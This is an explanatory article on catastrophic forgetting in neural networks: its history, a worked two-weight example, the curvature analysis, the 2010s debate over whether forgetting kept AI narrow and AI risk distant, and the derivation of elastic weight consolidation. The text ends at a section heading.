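# Catastrophic forgetting and the 2010s argument that neural networks could not accumulate skills

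## What is catastrophic forgetting, and why does it happen?

Catastrophic forgetting, also called catastrophic interference, is the large, often abrupt loss of an earlier skill when a neural network trains on something new. Psychologists who used small networks as models of human memory described it in 1989 and 1990. It drew new attention in the 2010s, when networks had become good at single tasks but still could not learn many in turn, as people do. *Overcoming catastrophic forgetting in neural networks* (Kirkpatrick, Pascanu and colleagues at the AI company DeepMind, 2016) called the lack of methods for such continual learning "a key barrier to the development of artificial general intelligence", meaning AI with something like the full range of human abilities.

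A neural network is a mathematical function with many adjustable numbers, called weights. Its input is a set of numbers, such as the brightness of each pixel in a photograph. Each layer of the network multiplies the numbers it receives by weights, adds up the results and applies a simple non-linear function to the sums. The numbers produced by the last layer encode an answer. Training means adjusting the weights until the answers are good. The loss measures how bad the answers are, and it is at or near zero when they match the targets.

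Training also requires the gradient, a list with one entry per weight. Each entry gives how fast the loss would rise if that weight increased slightly. Gradient descent subtracts a small multiple of the gradient from the weights, which lowers the loss slightly, and repeats this thousands or millions of times. The number that multiplies the gradient is called the step size, or learning rate.

Suppose a network has to learn two tasks, A and B. In joint training, the examples of both are mixed together, and the weights settle where the losses on both tasks are low. In sequential training, the network trains on A until it does well, then on B with no further access to A's examples. Most machine learning is joint training in this sense, even within a single task, because programmers shuffle the data first. Riemer, Cases and colleagues (2018), in *Learning to Learn without Forgetting by Maximizing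 Transfer and Minimizing Interference*, observe that the standard methods assume examples drawn from one unchanging distribution, and that networks tend to struggle when this assumption fails. Kirkpatrick and colleagues explain forgetting in much the same terms, saying that in sequential training the weights that mattered for A change to suit B. Interleaving the data prevents this because training then adjusts the weights to suit both tasks.

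### The early experiments

The best-known demonstration is a 1989 experiment by the psychologists Michael McCloskey and Neal Cohen, described in *Catastrophic forgetting in connectionist networks* (French, 1999), a review of the first decade of research. They first trained a standard network on the 17 "ones" addition facts, 1+1 through 9+1 and 1+2 through 1+9, until it got all of them right. Then they trained it on the 17 "twos" facts and kept testing it on the ones. Within one to five trials of the new material, correct answers on the ones dropped from 100% to 20%. Five trials later the figure was 1%, and by 15 trials the network got none of them right. An answer counted as correct only if every output unit came within 0.5 of its target, but a slightly looser criterion would hardly have raised the final score.

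Some interference is normal in people too, so McCloskey and Cohen also simulated a classic human experiment. In 1959 Jean Barnes and Benton Underwood had asked volunteers to learn a list of paired items (A–B) and then a second list that paired the same cues with new responses (A–C). McClelland, McNaughton and O'Reilly compared the two results in *Why There Are Complementary Learning Systems in the Hippocampus and Neocortex* (1995). People lost the first list gradually and could still recall more than half of it once they had learned the second as well as they were going to. The network lost practically all of the first list before it got even one item of the second right. This happened even though part of the network's input indicated which list it was being tested on, so the lists did not contradict each other and a suitable set of weights could have stored both.

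Roger Ratcliff reached a similar result independently. In *Connectionist models of recognition memory* (1990), he used networks that learn to reproduce their input as their output, and counted an item as recognised if the network reproduced it well. He presented items one after another, as in a standard memory experiment, and found that the networks rapidly forgot well-learned items as new ones came in. Their ability to tell studied items from new ones also either fell or fluctuated with further learning, although one would expect more study to improve it. French describes a mechanism that would produce this confusion. Noel and Amanda Sharkey worked it out in 1995 and named it catastrophic remembering. A network that has learned to copy enough patterns can copy any pattern, so it recognises every item, including new ones.

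The training method had been in wide use for some years before anyone warned about the problem. McCloskey and Cohen's explanation, which French quotes, is that researchers knew new learning disturbs old, but often described the effect "as if it were mild and/or readily avoided".

These first experiments tested hard cases. The word pairs were arbitrary, so learning one pair didn't help with another, and keeping the cues the same while changing the responses is close to the worst case for interference. French's review includes evidence that interference shrinks in more regular domains, especially after pretraining on a sample of the domain. The 1989 and 1990 results therefore showed that forgetting can be total, but not how bad it would be for a large network trained on natural data.

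For the deep learning era, the first broad study is by Goodfellow, Mirza and colleagues (2013), in *An Empirical Investigation of Catastrophic Forgetting in Gradient-Based Neural Networks*, who remark that the subject had received little attention since the revival of neural networks in 2006. They used three pairs of tasks:

- Recognising handwritten digits from MNIST, a standard collection of images, with the pixels scrambled in one fixed way for the old task and in another fixed way for the new one.
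- Judging whether Amazon reviews are positive or negative, in one product category and then in another.
- Amazon reviews together with MNIST digits, two tasks with nothing obvious in common.

For each pair, they compared plain gradient descent with dropout, which switches off a random selection of the network's units at every example so that no unit can rely too much on any other. They combined each method with four activation functions (the simple non-linear function inside each unit) and tried 25 random settings per combination, for a total of 200 networks per pair of tasks. Each network trained on the old task until its error on held-out examples had not improved for 100 passes through the data. It then trained on the new task until the combined error on both had not improved for 100 passes. For each combination, a trade-off curve showed the lowest error on the new task that any of the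 25 networks reached at each level of error on the old one.

Dropout gave the best curve on all three pairs. The activation functions had no stable ranking, and one that an earlier paper had recommended as resistant to forgetting came last on the two sets of Amazon reviews when combined with plain gradient descent. The stopping rule makes this an easier test than McCloskey and Cohen's, because the experimenters monitored performance on the old task while the network trained on the new one, so the comparison between methods is more informative than the absolute amount of forgetting.

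Goodfellow and colleagues suspected that dropout helps reduce forgetting by allowing bigger networks. The best dropout network for MNIST had 56.48% more parameters than the best one without it, and a larger network may have spare capacity after learning the first task. But dropout also helped on the dissimilar pair of tasks, where the best networks were mostly smaller, so spare capacity cannot be the full explanation.

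### An example with two weights

A network can forget even when it has enough capacity for both tasks, as an example small enough to work out by hand shows. The network has two inputs, x1 and x2, and two weights, w1 and w2, and its output is w1·x1 + w2·x2. The loss is half the squared difference between the output and the target. Task A is a single example with input (1, 0) and target 1. Task B is a single example with input (1, 1) and target 0. Both weights start at zero.

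On task A the output is w1, so the loss is ½(w1 − 1)² and the gradient is (w1 − 1, 0). The second weight doesn't affect the output, so it doesn't change. Gradient descent raises w1 to 1 and stops at (1, 0), where the loss on A is zero.

On task B the output is w1 + w2, which should be 0 but is 1 when the weights are (1, 0). Both weights affect the output equally, so both entries of the gradient equal w1 + w2, and training lowers the weights by the same amount until they cancel at (0.5, −0.5). The output on B is now correct, but the output on A, which is w1, has dropped from 1 to 0.5.

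| Stage | Weights (w1, w2) | Answer on A (target 1) | Answer on B (target 0) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (0, 0) | 0 | 0 |
| After training on A | (1, 0) | 1 | 1 |
| After training on B | (0.5, −0.5) | 0.5 | 0 |
| After A again | (1, −0.5) | 1 | 0.5 |
| After B again | (0.75, −0.75) | 0.75 | 0 |
| Joint training | (1, −1) | 1 | 0 |

The weights (1, −1) solve both tasks exactly. Joint training minimises ½(w1 − 1)² + ½(w1 + w2)², whose only minimum is at (1, −1), so gradient descent with a small enough step converges there. The network therefore has the capacity for both tasks, and the forgetting comes from training on them one after the other.

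Training on B misses the shared solution, (1, −1), because gradient descent on a new task ends at the nearest point that solves it. From (1, 0), the nearest solution to B is (0.5, −0.5), about 0.71 away, while (1, −1) is 1 away. B's loss is zero at both points, so it doesn't favor (1, −1). *How catastrophic can catastrophic forgetting be in linear regression?* (Evron, Moroshko and colleagues, 2022) uses this property of gradient descent to work out the general theory for models of this kind, which have more weights than a task needs and for which some setting of the weights solves every task.

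The lower rows of the table show the two tasks alternating. The error on A after each round is 0.5, then 0.25, then 0.125, and the weights approach (1, −1). Evron and colleagues prove more generally that if a fixed set of such tasks keeps repeating, even the worst-case forgetting goes to zero, though perhaps slowly. They also show that if the tasks are unrestricted and never repeat, some sequences make forgetting as bad as it could be.

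Forgetting also depends on how the tasks are related. Evron and colleagues find that after a single pass, tasks at an intermediate angle to each other cause the most forgetting. In the two-weight case, if the angle between the two inputs is θ and the joint solution stays fixed, the error left on A is proportional to sin θ · cos θ. At 90 degrees the error is zero, because the tasks depend on separate weights. Near 0 degrees it is small, because the tasks are nearly the same and learning A has almost solved B already. The error is largest at 45 degrees, which is the angle between (1, 0) and (1, 1) in the example above.

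Half of the skill on A survived, but only because B's loss has a whole line of lowest points, so where training ends depends on where it began. Goodfellow and colleagues point out that some other learning systems forget more. A support vector machine, an older type of classifier, reaches the same configuration wherever it starts, so one trained on A and then on B forgets everything about A except what the two tasks share by chance.

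### Gradients and curvature

A real network has millions of weights or more, and nobody can follow each of them by hand. One can still say what a single small step does. Write g_A and g_B for the gradients of the two losses and η for the step size. A step on B moves the weights by −η·g_B, and the loss on A then changes by approximately

−η (g_A · g_B)

where the dot stands for the dot product: multiply the two lists entry by entry and add up the results. If the gradients point in broadly the same direction, the dot product is positive and a step on B lowers A's loss too. If they point in opposing directions, it is negative and the step on B raises A's loss.

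Bengio, Pineau and Precup (2020), in *Interference and Generalization in Temporal Difference Learning*, define interference as this dot product and call it constructive or destructive depending on its sign. Riemer and colleagues call the positive case transfer and only the negative case interference. They add that both effects come from shared weights, which explains why forgetting is so hard to eliminate by design. If two examples depend on entirely separate weights, the dot product is zero, and learning one can neither harm nor help the other.

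A simulation by McClelland and colleagues shows the benefit of sharing weights. They trained a small network on facts about plants and animals, including robins and canaries, and then added the fact that a sparrow is a bird to the training examples. The network correctly answered other questions about sparrows wherever the answers for robins and canaries agree, though it had never trained on those questions. A network with separate weights for every concept could not have produced those answers.

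When a network finishes training on A, it sits at or near a minimum of A's loss, where the gradient g_A is about zero. The dot product g_A · g_B is then also about zero, so to a first approximation the first step on B does not increase A's loss. Forgetting begins because of the curvature of A's loss, which determines how steeply the loss rises as the weights move away from the minimum. Once the weights have moved, g_A is no longer zero, and if it opposes g_B, further steps on B also increase A's loss to first order.

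In the two-weight example, training on B starts at (1, 0) with a step size of 0.1. The first step moves the weights to (0.9, −0.1) and raises A's loss from 0 to 0.005, entirely because of curvature. The second step raises A's loss by more than twice as much, to about 0.016, and most of that increase comes from the dot product, which is now negative. After the third step the loss is about 0.030. Later steps get smaller as the weights approach a solution for B, and A's loss levels off at 0.125.

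Mirzadeh, Pascanu and colleagues (2020), in *Understanding the Role of Training Regimes in Continual Learning*, turn this into a formula for the total damage. Let Δw be the whole distance and direction that the weights travel while the network trains on B, and let H be the Hessian, the table of second derivatives that describes the curvature of A's loss at its minimum. Then

forgetting ≈ ½ Δwᵀ H Δw ≤ ½ λ ‖Δw‖²

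where λ is the largest curvature in any direction and ‖Δw‖ the length of the move. Forgetting is small if A's minimum is wide and flat, or if the weights do not travel far.

Mirzadeh and colleagues tested the idea by training networks on scrambled MNIST digits under two regimes. The "stable" regime used settings known to favour flat minima, such as dropout and a learning rate that starts high and decays, while the "plastic" regime did not. Their measure of forgetting averaged 19.4 with plastic training on both tasks and 1.6 with stable training on both. It was 4.8 when only the first task used stable training and 12.5 when only the second did. The shape of the minimum reached on the old task thus seems to matter more than how the network trains on the new one, as one would expect if curvature causes forgetting.

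The inequality is loose for large networks. It is exact only if the weights move in the direction of greatest curvature, and in a space of a million dimensions, a move unrelated to A will mostly be in directions where A's loss is nearly flat. This is a reason for some optimism. Kirkpatrick and colleagues similarly argue that many settings of the weights give the same performance, so a good solution to B probably exists close to the one already found for A. However, plain gradient descent has no particular tendency to find that solution.

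The approximation is valid only near the minimum, but it remains in use. *PLATE* (2026), a recent proposal for fine-tuning large models with less forgetting, also starts from the observation that the gradient term is about zero for a well-trained model, so the curvature term dominates small updates. *The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) notes that the bound becomes vacuous once the weights have moved a long way, which they often do. The same paper measures forgetting under those conditions in networks of several sizes and finds that it still correlates clearly with the sharpness of the loss. Curvature therefore predicts forgetting even where the derivation no longer applies, although this wider pattern has not yet been proved.

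Older writing on the subject described a more hazardous landscape. French writes of "weight cliffs", places where a tiny move destroys earlier learning, and cites as evidence a 1990 study by John Kolen and Jordan Pollack. They varied the initial weights of a very small network and found that minute differences could change its training time enormously. This is indirect evidence, because how long a network takes to learn something is different from how easily it loses it. Forgetting also doesn't require cliffs, since the two-weight network forgets half of what it knew on a landscape of smooth bowls and valleys.

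### Stability and plasticity

A system that keeps learning needs stability, the ability to keep old knowledge, and plasticity, the ability to take in new knowledge. The two conflict when old and new knowledge share the same weights. This conflict is called the stability–plasticity dilemma, a term that predates McCloskey and Cohen's experiments, and French treats catastrophic forgetting as an extreme case of it. A network with frozen weights would be perfectly stable but could learn nothing. Networks trained in the ordinary way are near the opposite extreme, and Mirzadeh and colleagues describe them as plastic but not stable. By plastic they mean that a single update can change a network's behaviour substantially, not that networks learn efficiently, since they need a great deal of data.

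An obvious compromise is to hold all the weights back a little while the network trains on B. In the two-weight example, this means adding a penalty to B's loss of ½k times the squared distance from (1, 0), where k sets the strength. The weights then settle at (1 − t, −t), with t = 1/(2 + k). With no penalty, t is 0.5 and the result is the same as before. With k = 2, t is 0.25, so the answer on A is 0.75 and the answer on B is 0.5, both wrong. With a very large k, A stays perfect but the network never learns B. Increasing k loses more plasticity than it gains in stability, and no value of k brings the weights near (1, −1).

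A penalty on w1 alone would do far better, since A does not depend on w2. Elastic weight consolidation, which Kirkpatrick and colleagues introduced in 2016, builds on this idea of protecting the weights that mattered most. The dilemma is real but less strict than it sounds, because how much a network must give up depends on which weights it protects.

Another early approach was to reduce the overlap between the patterns of activity that different items produce in the network, so that a change made for one item would not affect the others. This worked, but McClelland and colleagues cite French's own earlier finding that less overlap also means much less use of structure that items have in common. A network built this way would keep its old facts but lose the use of shared structure that made the sparrow example possible.

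### How the brain may avoid the problem

People can learn one thing after another without erasing what they already know, so McClelland and colleagues asked what the brain has that the simulated networks lack. They proposed a second memory system, in a theory called complementary learning systems. The hippocampus, a structure deep in the temporal lobe, records a new experience quickly. It then reinstates that experience many times in the neocortex, the brain's large outer sheet, and the neocortical connections change only a little each time. Old and new memories therefore reach the neocortex interleaved, as in joint training.

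McClelland and colleagues taught the same plant-and-animal network about penguins, birds that can swim but cannot fly. In what they called focused learning, the network trained on the penguin facts alone. It learned them quickly, but it also came to treat all animals, and to some degree plants, as swimmers that do not fly. Its answers about fish improved slightly, while those about other birds became much worse. In interleaved learning, they added the penguin facts to the full set of old ones and kept the learning rate the same. The network took far longer to learn about penguins, but its other knowledge was hardly affected.

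They also give two reasons why learning has to be slow as well as interleaved. First, each experience is only a sample of the world, and small adjustments let the weights reflect an average over many samples instead of the latest one. Second, in a network with several layers, the right change for one weight depends on the values of the others, so large simultaneous changes undermine each other.

The biological evidence comes from memory loss. People with damage to the hippocampus and its surroundings have great trouble forming new memories of facts and events. They often also lose memories from the period just before the injury, which in severe cases extends back 15 years or more, while much older memories survive. In two studies, rats whose hippocampus was damaged within a day of an experience behaved as if it had never happened, while rats damaged later remembered it much better. Simple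 fading cannot explain why older memories are stronger, so something must have moved or changed form in the meantime. This supports the idea of a gradual transfer out of the hippocampus. It is weaker evidence that the transfer exists to prevent interference, a claim supported mainly by the simulations. Based on experiments in mice, Kirkpatrick and colleagues favour another mechanism, in which the cortex may protect old skills by making the synapses that carry them less changeable.

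If interleaving protects human memory, animals should be vulnerable to forgetting when they learn things strictly in sequence. French reports one experiment consistent with this. Rats learned to expect food 40 seconds after the start of a trial, then 8 seconds, then 40 again. They were no quicker to relearn the 40-second interval than they had been to learn the 8-second one, as if they had retained nothing from the first training. Other rats learned both intervals during the same period, with food sometimes at 8 seconds and sometimes at 40. When the schedule later changed from one interval to the other and back, they adjusted quickly each time.

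## How did forgetting become an argument that AI would stay narrow?

By 2016 neural networks could beat people at Go and at many video games, yet a network that had mastered one game still lost it on learning the next. That weakness invited a conclusion about AI as a whole, in four steps:

1. A network that trains on one task and then on another loses the first.
2. So each skill needs a network of its own.
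3. General intelligence needs a single system that accumulates skills.
4. So general AI is far off, and so is any danger from it.

Many people held, for various reasons, that each AI system could do only one thing, and that general AI and its dangers were therefore distant. This narrowness argument did not depend on forgetting, but forgetting gave it a mechanism: networks were narrow because of how they learned, and would stay narrow until somebody changed that.

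It is hard to find anyone who put all four steps together. The researchers who worked on forgetting thought general AI would need a solution to it, and they were trying to find one. The people best known for calling the danger remote were mostly thinking of other shortcomings of AI. The full argument has to be assembled from several people's remarks, and the links between those remarks are its weakest points.

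### Hadsell and the Atari games

In October 2016 the technology site The Verge published *These are three of the biggest problems facing today’s AI*, based on a deep learning conference in London. One of the problems was that nobody could create an AI good at more than one task. Raia Hadsell, a research scientist at DeepMind, told the site that no existing network or method could learn to identify images, play Space Invaders and listen to music. The problem also arose with tasks of the same kind. In February 2015 DeepMind had announced a system that learned 49 Atari games, but it had to retrain for each one. Hadsell explained that if a network trains on all the games at once, their rules interfere with one another, and if it trains on them in turn, it forgets the earlier ones. General AI would have to learn multiple tasks, she said, "but we can't even learn multiple games."

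The Atari system was already general in one respect, since the same learning algorithm worked on game after game, but each training run produced a set of weights that played only one game. MIT Technology Review made this distinction in 2020 about Agent57, a later DeepMind system that could learn any of 57 Atari games, but only one at a time. The magazine added that most of the best deep learning models were "good at one thing and one thing only".

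Hadsell's remark was too strong if taken literally. Later that year, she, Kirkpatrick and their colleagues cited two 2015 papers in which joint training had produced single agents that played several Atari games. Those agents had learned from separate networks that each knew one game, so Hadsell may have meant that no network could learn several games directly. Either way, these agents weaken the argument, because forgetting forces engineers to use a separate network for each skill only if they cannot collect examples of every task in advance.

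Kirkpatrick and colleagues were not satisfied with that because, they wrote, tasks in the real world may arrive without labels, switch unpredictably and not recur for a long time. A system could store its old data and replay it, but the store would have to grow in proportion to the number of tasks, which they considered impractical. This is a good case for continual learning in a robot that has to cope with whatever it meets, but a weaker one for a system whose makers can gather the data beforehand. When they wrote of a "key barrier", they did not distinguish between the two.

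They also used that phrase to introduce elastic weight consolidation, a way past the barrier. They wrote that researchers had widely thought forgetting was inevitable in neural networks, and they set out to show that it was not. In The Verge, Hadsell also treated forgetting as a problem to solve. She described a remedy her team had published in June, which links separate networks so that a new one can draw on the older ones, and pointed out its main drawback, that the chain eventually becomes too large to handle. She did not estimate how long general AI would take.

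Most of the article's pessimism came from its framing. The Verge opened by saying that talking digital assistants did not mean true AI was much closer. After Hadsell described the limits of her own method, The Verge added that a human-level intelligence able to write a poem, solve differential equations and design a chair was another matter altogether.

The same article also quoted Murray Shanahan, a professor of cognitive robotics at Imperial College London, on a different failing. People can see that Breakout resembles Pong, and can also see much more distant similarities, such as between an atom and the solar system. Shanahan thought deep learning would need help from older, symbolic methods to make such connections. This is a problem of transfer, which means applying what one has learned to something new. A network could remember every game it had played and still learn each new one from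 scratch, so a cure for forgetting would not necessarily make a system general.

### DARPA's case for machines that keep learning

DARPA, the US Defense Department's research agency, built a funding programme on a related complaint. DARPA's *Toward Machines that Improve with Experience* (2017) announced the four-year Lifelong Learning Machines programme. In it, the programme's manager, Hava Siegelmann, argued that programmers cannot anticipate every situation a system will meet. When a new kind of situation came up, operators had to take the system out of service and retrain it with additional data, which she said was "just not scalable". The main example was the driverless car, which DARPA wanted to become safer by learning from what happened to it on the road, including accidents.

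Forgetting is part of what makes retraining cumbersome. If a car could train on a new situation without damaging what it already knew, there would be much less reason to take it off the road. DARPA therefore asked, on its *L2M* programme page, for systems that apply old skills to new situations "without forgetting previous learning".

However, Siegelmann and Hadsell described slightly different limitations. Hadsell was concerned with how many skills one network can hold, and Siegelmann with whether a system can learn new skills after deployment. Joint training removes only the first limitation, so a network with hundreds of skills could still be unable to learn another once it is in use.

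The programme is ambiguous evidence about timing. Siegelmann called learning from experience a longstanding and elusive goal, and DARPA described basic understanding of it as immature. But DARPA was willing to pay for four years of work on new mechanisms, which suggests it expected some progress within years.

### Forgetting in the press

The subject suited journalists because the demonstration is easy to picture. A writer for UnHerd, a British opinion site, visited Hadsell at DeepMind and described how she trained a network on Pong and then on Breakout. The network had been winning every game of Pong 20–0, but after training on Breakout it lost every game 0–20. The article presented forgetting as a research problem with partial remedies, many of which freeze the connections that matter most for old tasks and so leave fewer free for new ones. Hadsell speculated that something similar explains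 why people remember nothing of their earliest years, when the brain's connections are dense, weak and unprotected.

Axios' *Saving AI from catastrophic forgetting* (2019) used the term more loosely, applying it both to losing an old task when learning a new one and to failing to understand a pronoun when the person it refers to appeared one sentence earlier. The second is a failure to use information in the current input, and it can happen in a network whose weights never change. A reader who took both for the same fault would think that neural networks had a general memory problem, and would expect progress on one failure to depend on progress on the other.

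The phrase "one-trick pony" caused a similar confusion. MIT Technology Review (2017) used it to describe the whole field's dependence on one thirty-year-old method for training networks with many layers. Relying on one training method does not by itself limit how many skills a system can learn.

### Etzioni and the distance of danger

In the same month as Hadsell's interview, Scientific American's *AI Is Not out to Get Us* gave the best-known version of the conclusion. It quoted the computer scientist Oren Etzioni, who then ran the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence in Seattle. He said that AI had so far produced only "narrow savants", each able to do one little thing very well. He also said that human-level AI was at least 25 years off, and that the existential risks people such as Elon Musk talked about were "decades away if not centuries away".

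Etzioni's argument differed from the one in The Verge, which had called the same systems "idiot savants". He did not mention forgetting and was worried about data, reasoning and language. AlphaGo, DeepMind's Go program, had processed 30 million positions, while a student preparing for an exam cannot look at 30 million earlier exams. No program could read a chapter of a book and answer questions about it, as a ten-year-old can. His institute had offered $50,000 for software that could pass an eighth-grade science test. More than 780 teams worked on it for several months, but none scored above 60% even on the multiple-choice questions.

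Etzioni's case did not depend on Hadsell's and gained little from it, because the programs would still have failed the science test even if someone had completely solved catastrophic forgetting in 2016. He came closer to her position in Spectra's *Why we are in danger of overestimating AI*, where he called for a move from savants that tackle a single problem to broader AI that can handle several. But he added that it should do so without a massive data set for each task, so the amount of data was still a large part of his complaint.

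Etzioni based his timeline on a poll in which he asked the fellows of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, a scientific society, when a computer would be as smart as people in the broad sense. None said within 10 years, 67% said 25 years or more, 25% said never, and the remaining 8% or so presumably chose something in between. The poll is better evidence than an inference from what current systems cannot do, because the fellows could weigh everything they knew about the field. But it shows only what experts expected, and Etzioni granted that they could be wrong.

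He said it was certainly possible that AI could doom the human race over a thousand years, but that talk of this should not distract from its effects on jobs and weapons. He disagreed with those who raised the alarm largely about when the danger would come. He also allowed that narrow systems could do harm, as DARPA did when it warned that systems limited to their training are subject to safety hazards outside it. If general AI is far off, so are the dangers that require it, but other dangers may be nearer.

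Yann LeCun, who then led AI research at Facebook, made a similar argument in an interview with The Verge in October 2017. He said machines beat people in particular areas, but in general intelligence they were not even close to a rat. He thought they lacked the ability to learn basic things about the world as people and animals do, which again is a different problem from forgetting.

Demis Hassabis, a co-founder of DeepMind, was connected to both sides of the argument. He co-wrote Kirkpatrick's paper, and Slashdot's *Artificial General Intelligence is Nowhere Close To Being a Reality*, which summarised a VentureBeat report of December 2018, cited him as doubting that deep networks were the harbinger of superintelligent robots. The headline presented this doubt as a claim about how far off general AI was. Yet Hassabis ran a company founded to work towards general AI, and a person can doubt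 that deep networks are sufficient while still expecting to find whatever else is needed.

### Hawkins, who came closest to the whole argument

Jeff Hawkins gave the fullest version of this argument in *A Thousand Brains* (2021). Hawkins founded the handheld computer company Palm and later led a research team that studies the neocortex. He writes that a neural network can learn to play Go or to drive a car, but that the same network cannot do both. He defines a general-purpose machine as one that can learn many things "without erasing its memory and starting over". Learning continuously is the first of the four abilities he thinks an intelligent machine must have.

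Hawkins also has a biological explanation for how people learn continuously. He says that when a neuron learns a new pattern, it forms new synapses on one branch of its dendrites, the tree-like extensions that receive signals, and the synapses on the other branches stay unchanged. Artificial neurons can't do this, which he gives as one reason AI systems cannot learn continuously. The equivalent in an artificial network would be to store new knowledge in separate weights, but the network would then lose the benefit of shared weights seen in the sparrow example.

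In the same book, Hawkins rejects the idea that intelligent machines are an existential risk. His rejection does not follow from his claims that a general intelligence must accumulate skills and that neural networks cannot. He argues that the neocortex learns a model of the world, which has no more desires than a map does, and that human drives come from older parts of the brain, which engineers do not have to copy. On this view, a machine with every human skill would still be harmless on its own, so whether networks forget makes no difference to its safety. Critics reply that a useful machine needs goals of some kind and that giving it safe ones is an unsolved problem, but this dispute does not depend on forgetting either.

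Richard Dawkins does raise narrowness in the foreword. He says that Hawkins does not fear superintelligent machines partly because the abilities that make a machine good at chess or Go do not equip it to cope with the real world. His examples of what is missing are a child's knowledge that liquids spill and paper rips, so he is talking about common sense.

Hawkins also did not think general AI was especially far off. In *What smart machines should learn from the neocortex*, he named learning without forgetting as something intelligent machines need but lack. The article appeared in IEEE Spectrum's 2017 special report *Can we copy the brain?*, and it opened with the claim that the solution was "finally coming within reach". He expected brain research and AI to combine over the next 20 years and bring in a new era of intelligent machines. In the book he is more cautious, expecting general-purpose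 AI to dominate in the later part of the century. In both, he treats general AI as achievable but existing deep learning as the wrong approach to it.

Hawkins also kept his opinion of the danger after the arrival of ChatGPT, a single system that could attempt a wide range of tasks. He told the journalist Sima Linwei, in *AI will not destroy humanity*, that chatbots know only the statistics of text and that he saw no direct existential risk from AI. If he had felt safe because each network could do only one thing, ChatGPT should have given him some pause. But his actual reason was about motives, which ChatGPT did not affect.

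### The reply at the time

Eliezer Yudkowsky, a researcher at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), disputed the inference that a capability is far away because researchers cannot achieve it now. In *There’s No Fire Alarm for Artificial General Intelligence* (2017), he wrote that important technologies very often "still seem decades away, five years before they show up", even to leading scientists. In one of his examples, Wilbur Wright told his brother in 1901 that powered flight was fifty years off, and they flew two years later. Yudkowsky argued that future researchers will have different tools, so what is very hard with today's methods may be easy with theirs.

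Suppose a researcher says that networks cannot even learn multiple games. Let p₅ be the probability of hearing this if a solution is 5 years away, and p₅₀ the probability if it is 50 years away. By Bayes' rule, hearing it multiplies the odds of "5 years" against "50 years" by p₅/p₅₀. A researcher would very probably say it in both cases, so the remark can be accurate about 2016 and still be almost useless for dating the solution. If p₅ is 0.9 and p₅₀ is 1, for example, the odds of the earlier date fall by only a tenth.

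A defender of the argument could answer that forgetting had gone unsolved for 27 years by 2016, and that such a problem is probably harder than a new one. The long delay is some evidence of difficulty, but weaker evidence than it seems. Goodfellow and colleagues noted that the problem had been neglected, so much of the delay may have come from lack of effort.

Optimists had also wrongly predicted many times that AI was near. When MetaFilter readers discussed Yudkowsky's essay, one objected that AI had been ten years away since before that reader was born. Yudkowsky's examples show that a long list of things networks could not do was poor evidence that general AI was far away in 2017, but given the optimists' record, they can't show that it was near.

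The essay's title comes from an experiment in which smoke entered a room where students were sitting. Students who were alone acted 75% of the time, while those in groups tended to wait, which Yudkowsky put down to fear of looking foolish. A fire alarm removes that fear because everyone knows it is acceptable to react. He argued that no event will do the same for general AI, so people who wait for one will wait too long. MIRI's *October 2017 Newsletter* (2017) highlighted his estimate that at best they will act too late to help much, and in the average case they will not act until it is essentially over. He also rejected the view that general AI was too remote for useful safety work, and pointed to published research agendas.

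Etzioni later wrote about "canaries", warning signs that would appear before human-level AI. In *New article from Oren Etzioni*, a post on the Effective Altruism Forum, a critic replied that the canaries would help only if they appeared well before general AI. The critic also thought that Etzioni would agree with the alarmists if he expected human-level AI much sooner. That seems a fair reading of his 2016 interview too, since he had accepted that AI could eventually be catastrophic.

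Forgetting was also an uncertain source of comfort, because if it was what kept general AI away, each advance against it brought general AI closer. DeepMind and DARPA were both working on the problem. *AGI soon, but Narrow works Better*, an entry for the philanthropic Future Fund's AI essay prize, drew an alarming conclusion from much the same premises. Its author, a self-described outsider, feared a single system that could add to its skills without limit, whether or not it had feelings or motives. The essay argued that such a system would be possible once two obstacles were gone, catastrophic forgetting and the difficulty of extracting causal relationships and formulae from observations.

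DARPA had planned for a milder version of this worry from the start. It wanted machines that learned while in use, but only within limits they could not override. So it asked for new learning methods and also for ways to monitor a system's behaviour, restrict how far it could adapt, and intervene when necessary.

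## What did elastic weight consolidation achieve?

Elastic weight consolidation (EWC), which Kirkpatrick, Hadsell and their colleagues published later in 2016, estimates how much each weight matters to an old task and keeps the important weights close to their old values while the network learns a new task. The results weaken the first step of the narrowness argument, that training on a new task destroys the old skill, although the network had a lot of help.

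### From Bayes' rule to a penalty

Kirkpatrick and colleagues treat training as a search for the most probable weights given the data. Write θ for the full list of weights, and D_A and D_B for the data of the two tasks. If the examples are independent once the weights are fixed, Bayes' rule gives

log p(θ | D_A, D_B) = log p(D_B | θ) + log p(θ | D_A) − log p(D_B | D_A)

The goal of joint training is to find the weights that maximize the left side. The first term on the right measures how well the weights predict B's data, and its negative is the ordinary loss on B, L_B(θ). (A squared-error loss fits this scheme if the targets follow a bell curve with variance 1 around the network's output.) The last term does not depend on the weights, so training can ignore it. Huszár (2017), in *On Quadratic Penalties in Elastic Weight Consolidation*, points out that the original paper mistakenly has log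 p(D_B) there, but the error is harmless because log p(D_B) does not depend on the weights either.

That leaves the middle term, log p(θ | D_A), which contains everything in A's data that is relevant to the weights. If engineers had this function, they could train on B alone and get the same result as training on A and B together. But it assigns a probability to every combination of what may be millions of weights, so nobody can compute or store it exactly.

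EWC approximates it. Training on A ended at a minimum, θ*_A, where the slope is zero, so close to that point the negative of the middle term is roughly a bowl:

−log p(θ | D_A) ≈ ½ (θ − θ*_A)ᵀ H (θ − θ*_A) + constant

Statisticians call this the Laplace approximation. It replaces the true distribution with a Gaussian, or bell curve, centred on θ*_A. Mirzadeh and colleagues later used the right side, apart from the constant, to estimate forgetting. So EWC in effect minimises the loss on B plus the expected damage to A.

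The Hessian H has an entry for every pair of weights, which comes to a trillion entries for a network with a million weights. EWC replaces it with the Fisher information, which for a single weight is

F_i = average of (∂ log p(y | x, θ) / ∂θ_i)²

Here x runs over A's inputs, and y over answers drawn from the network's own output distribution. F_i is large if a slight change in the weight would noticeably change the probabilities of the answers. Near a minimum, F_i matches the curvature of the loss. Computing it requires only first derivatives, which training computes anyway. It is also never negative, so moving a weight away from its old value never lowers the penalty.

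EWC keeps only these single-weight values, the diagonal of the full Fisher table, and ignores how weights interact. In Huszár's version of the derivation, the curvature of the bowl is F_i times the number of examples in A, and EWC replaces that number with an adjustable strength, λ. The loss to minimise while training on B is then

L(θ) = L_B(θ) + Σ_i (λ/2) F_i (θ_i − θ*_A,i)²

Kirkpatrick and colleagues compare the penalty to a set of springs, one per weight, with stiffer springs for more important weights. Earlier methods had also used a quadratic penalty in place of old data, but Kirkpatrick and colleagues say these were too slow for large models. The computation EWC requires grows only in proportion to the number of weights and the number of examples.

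### Two small examples

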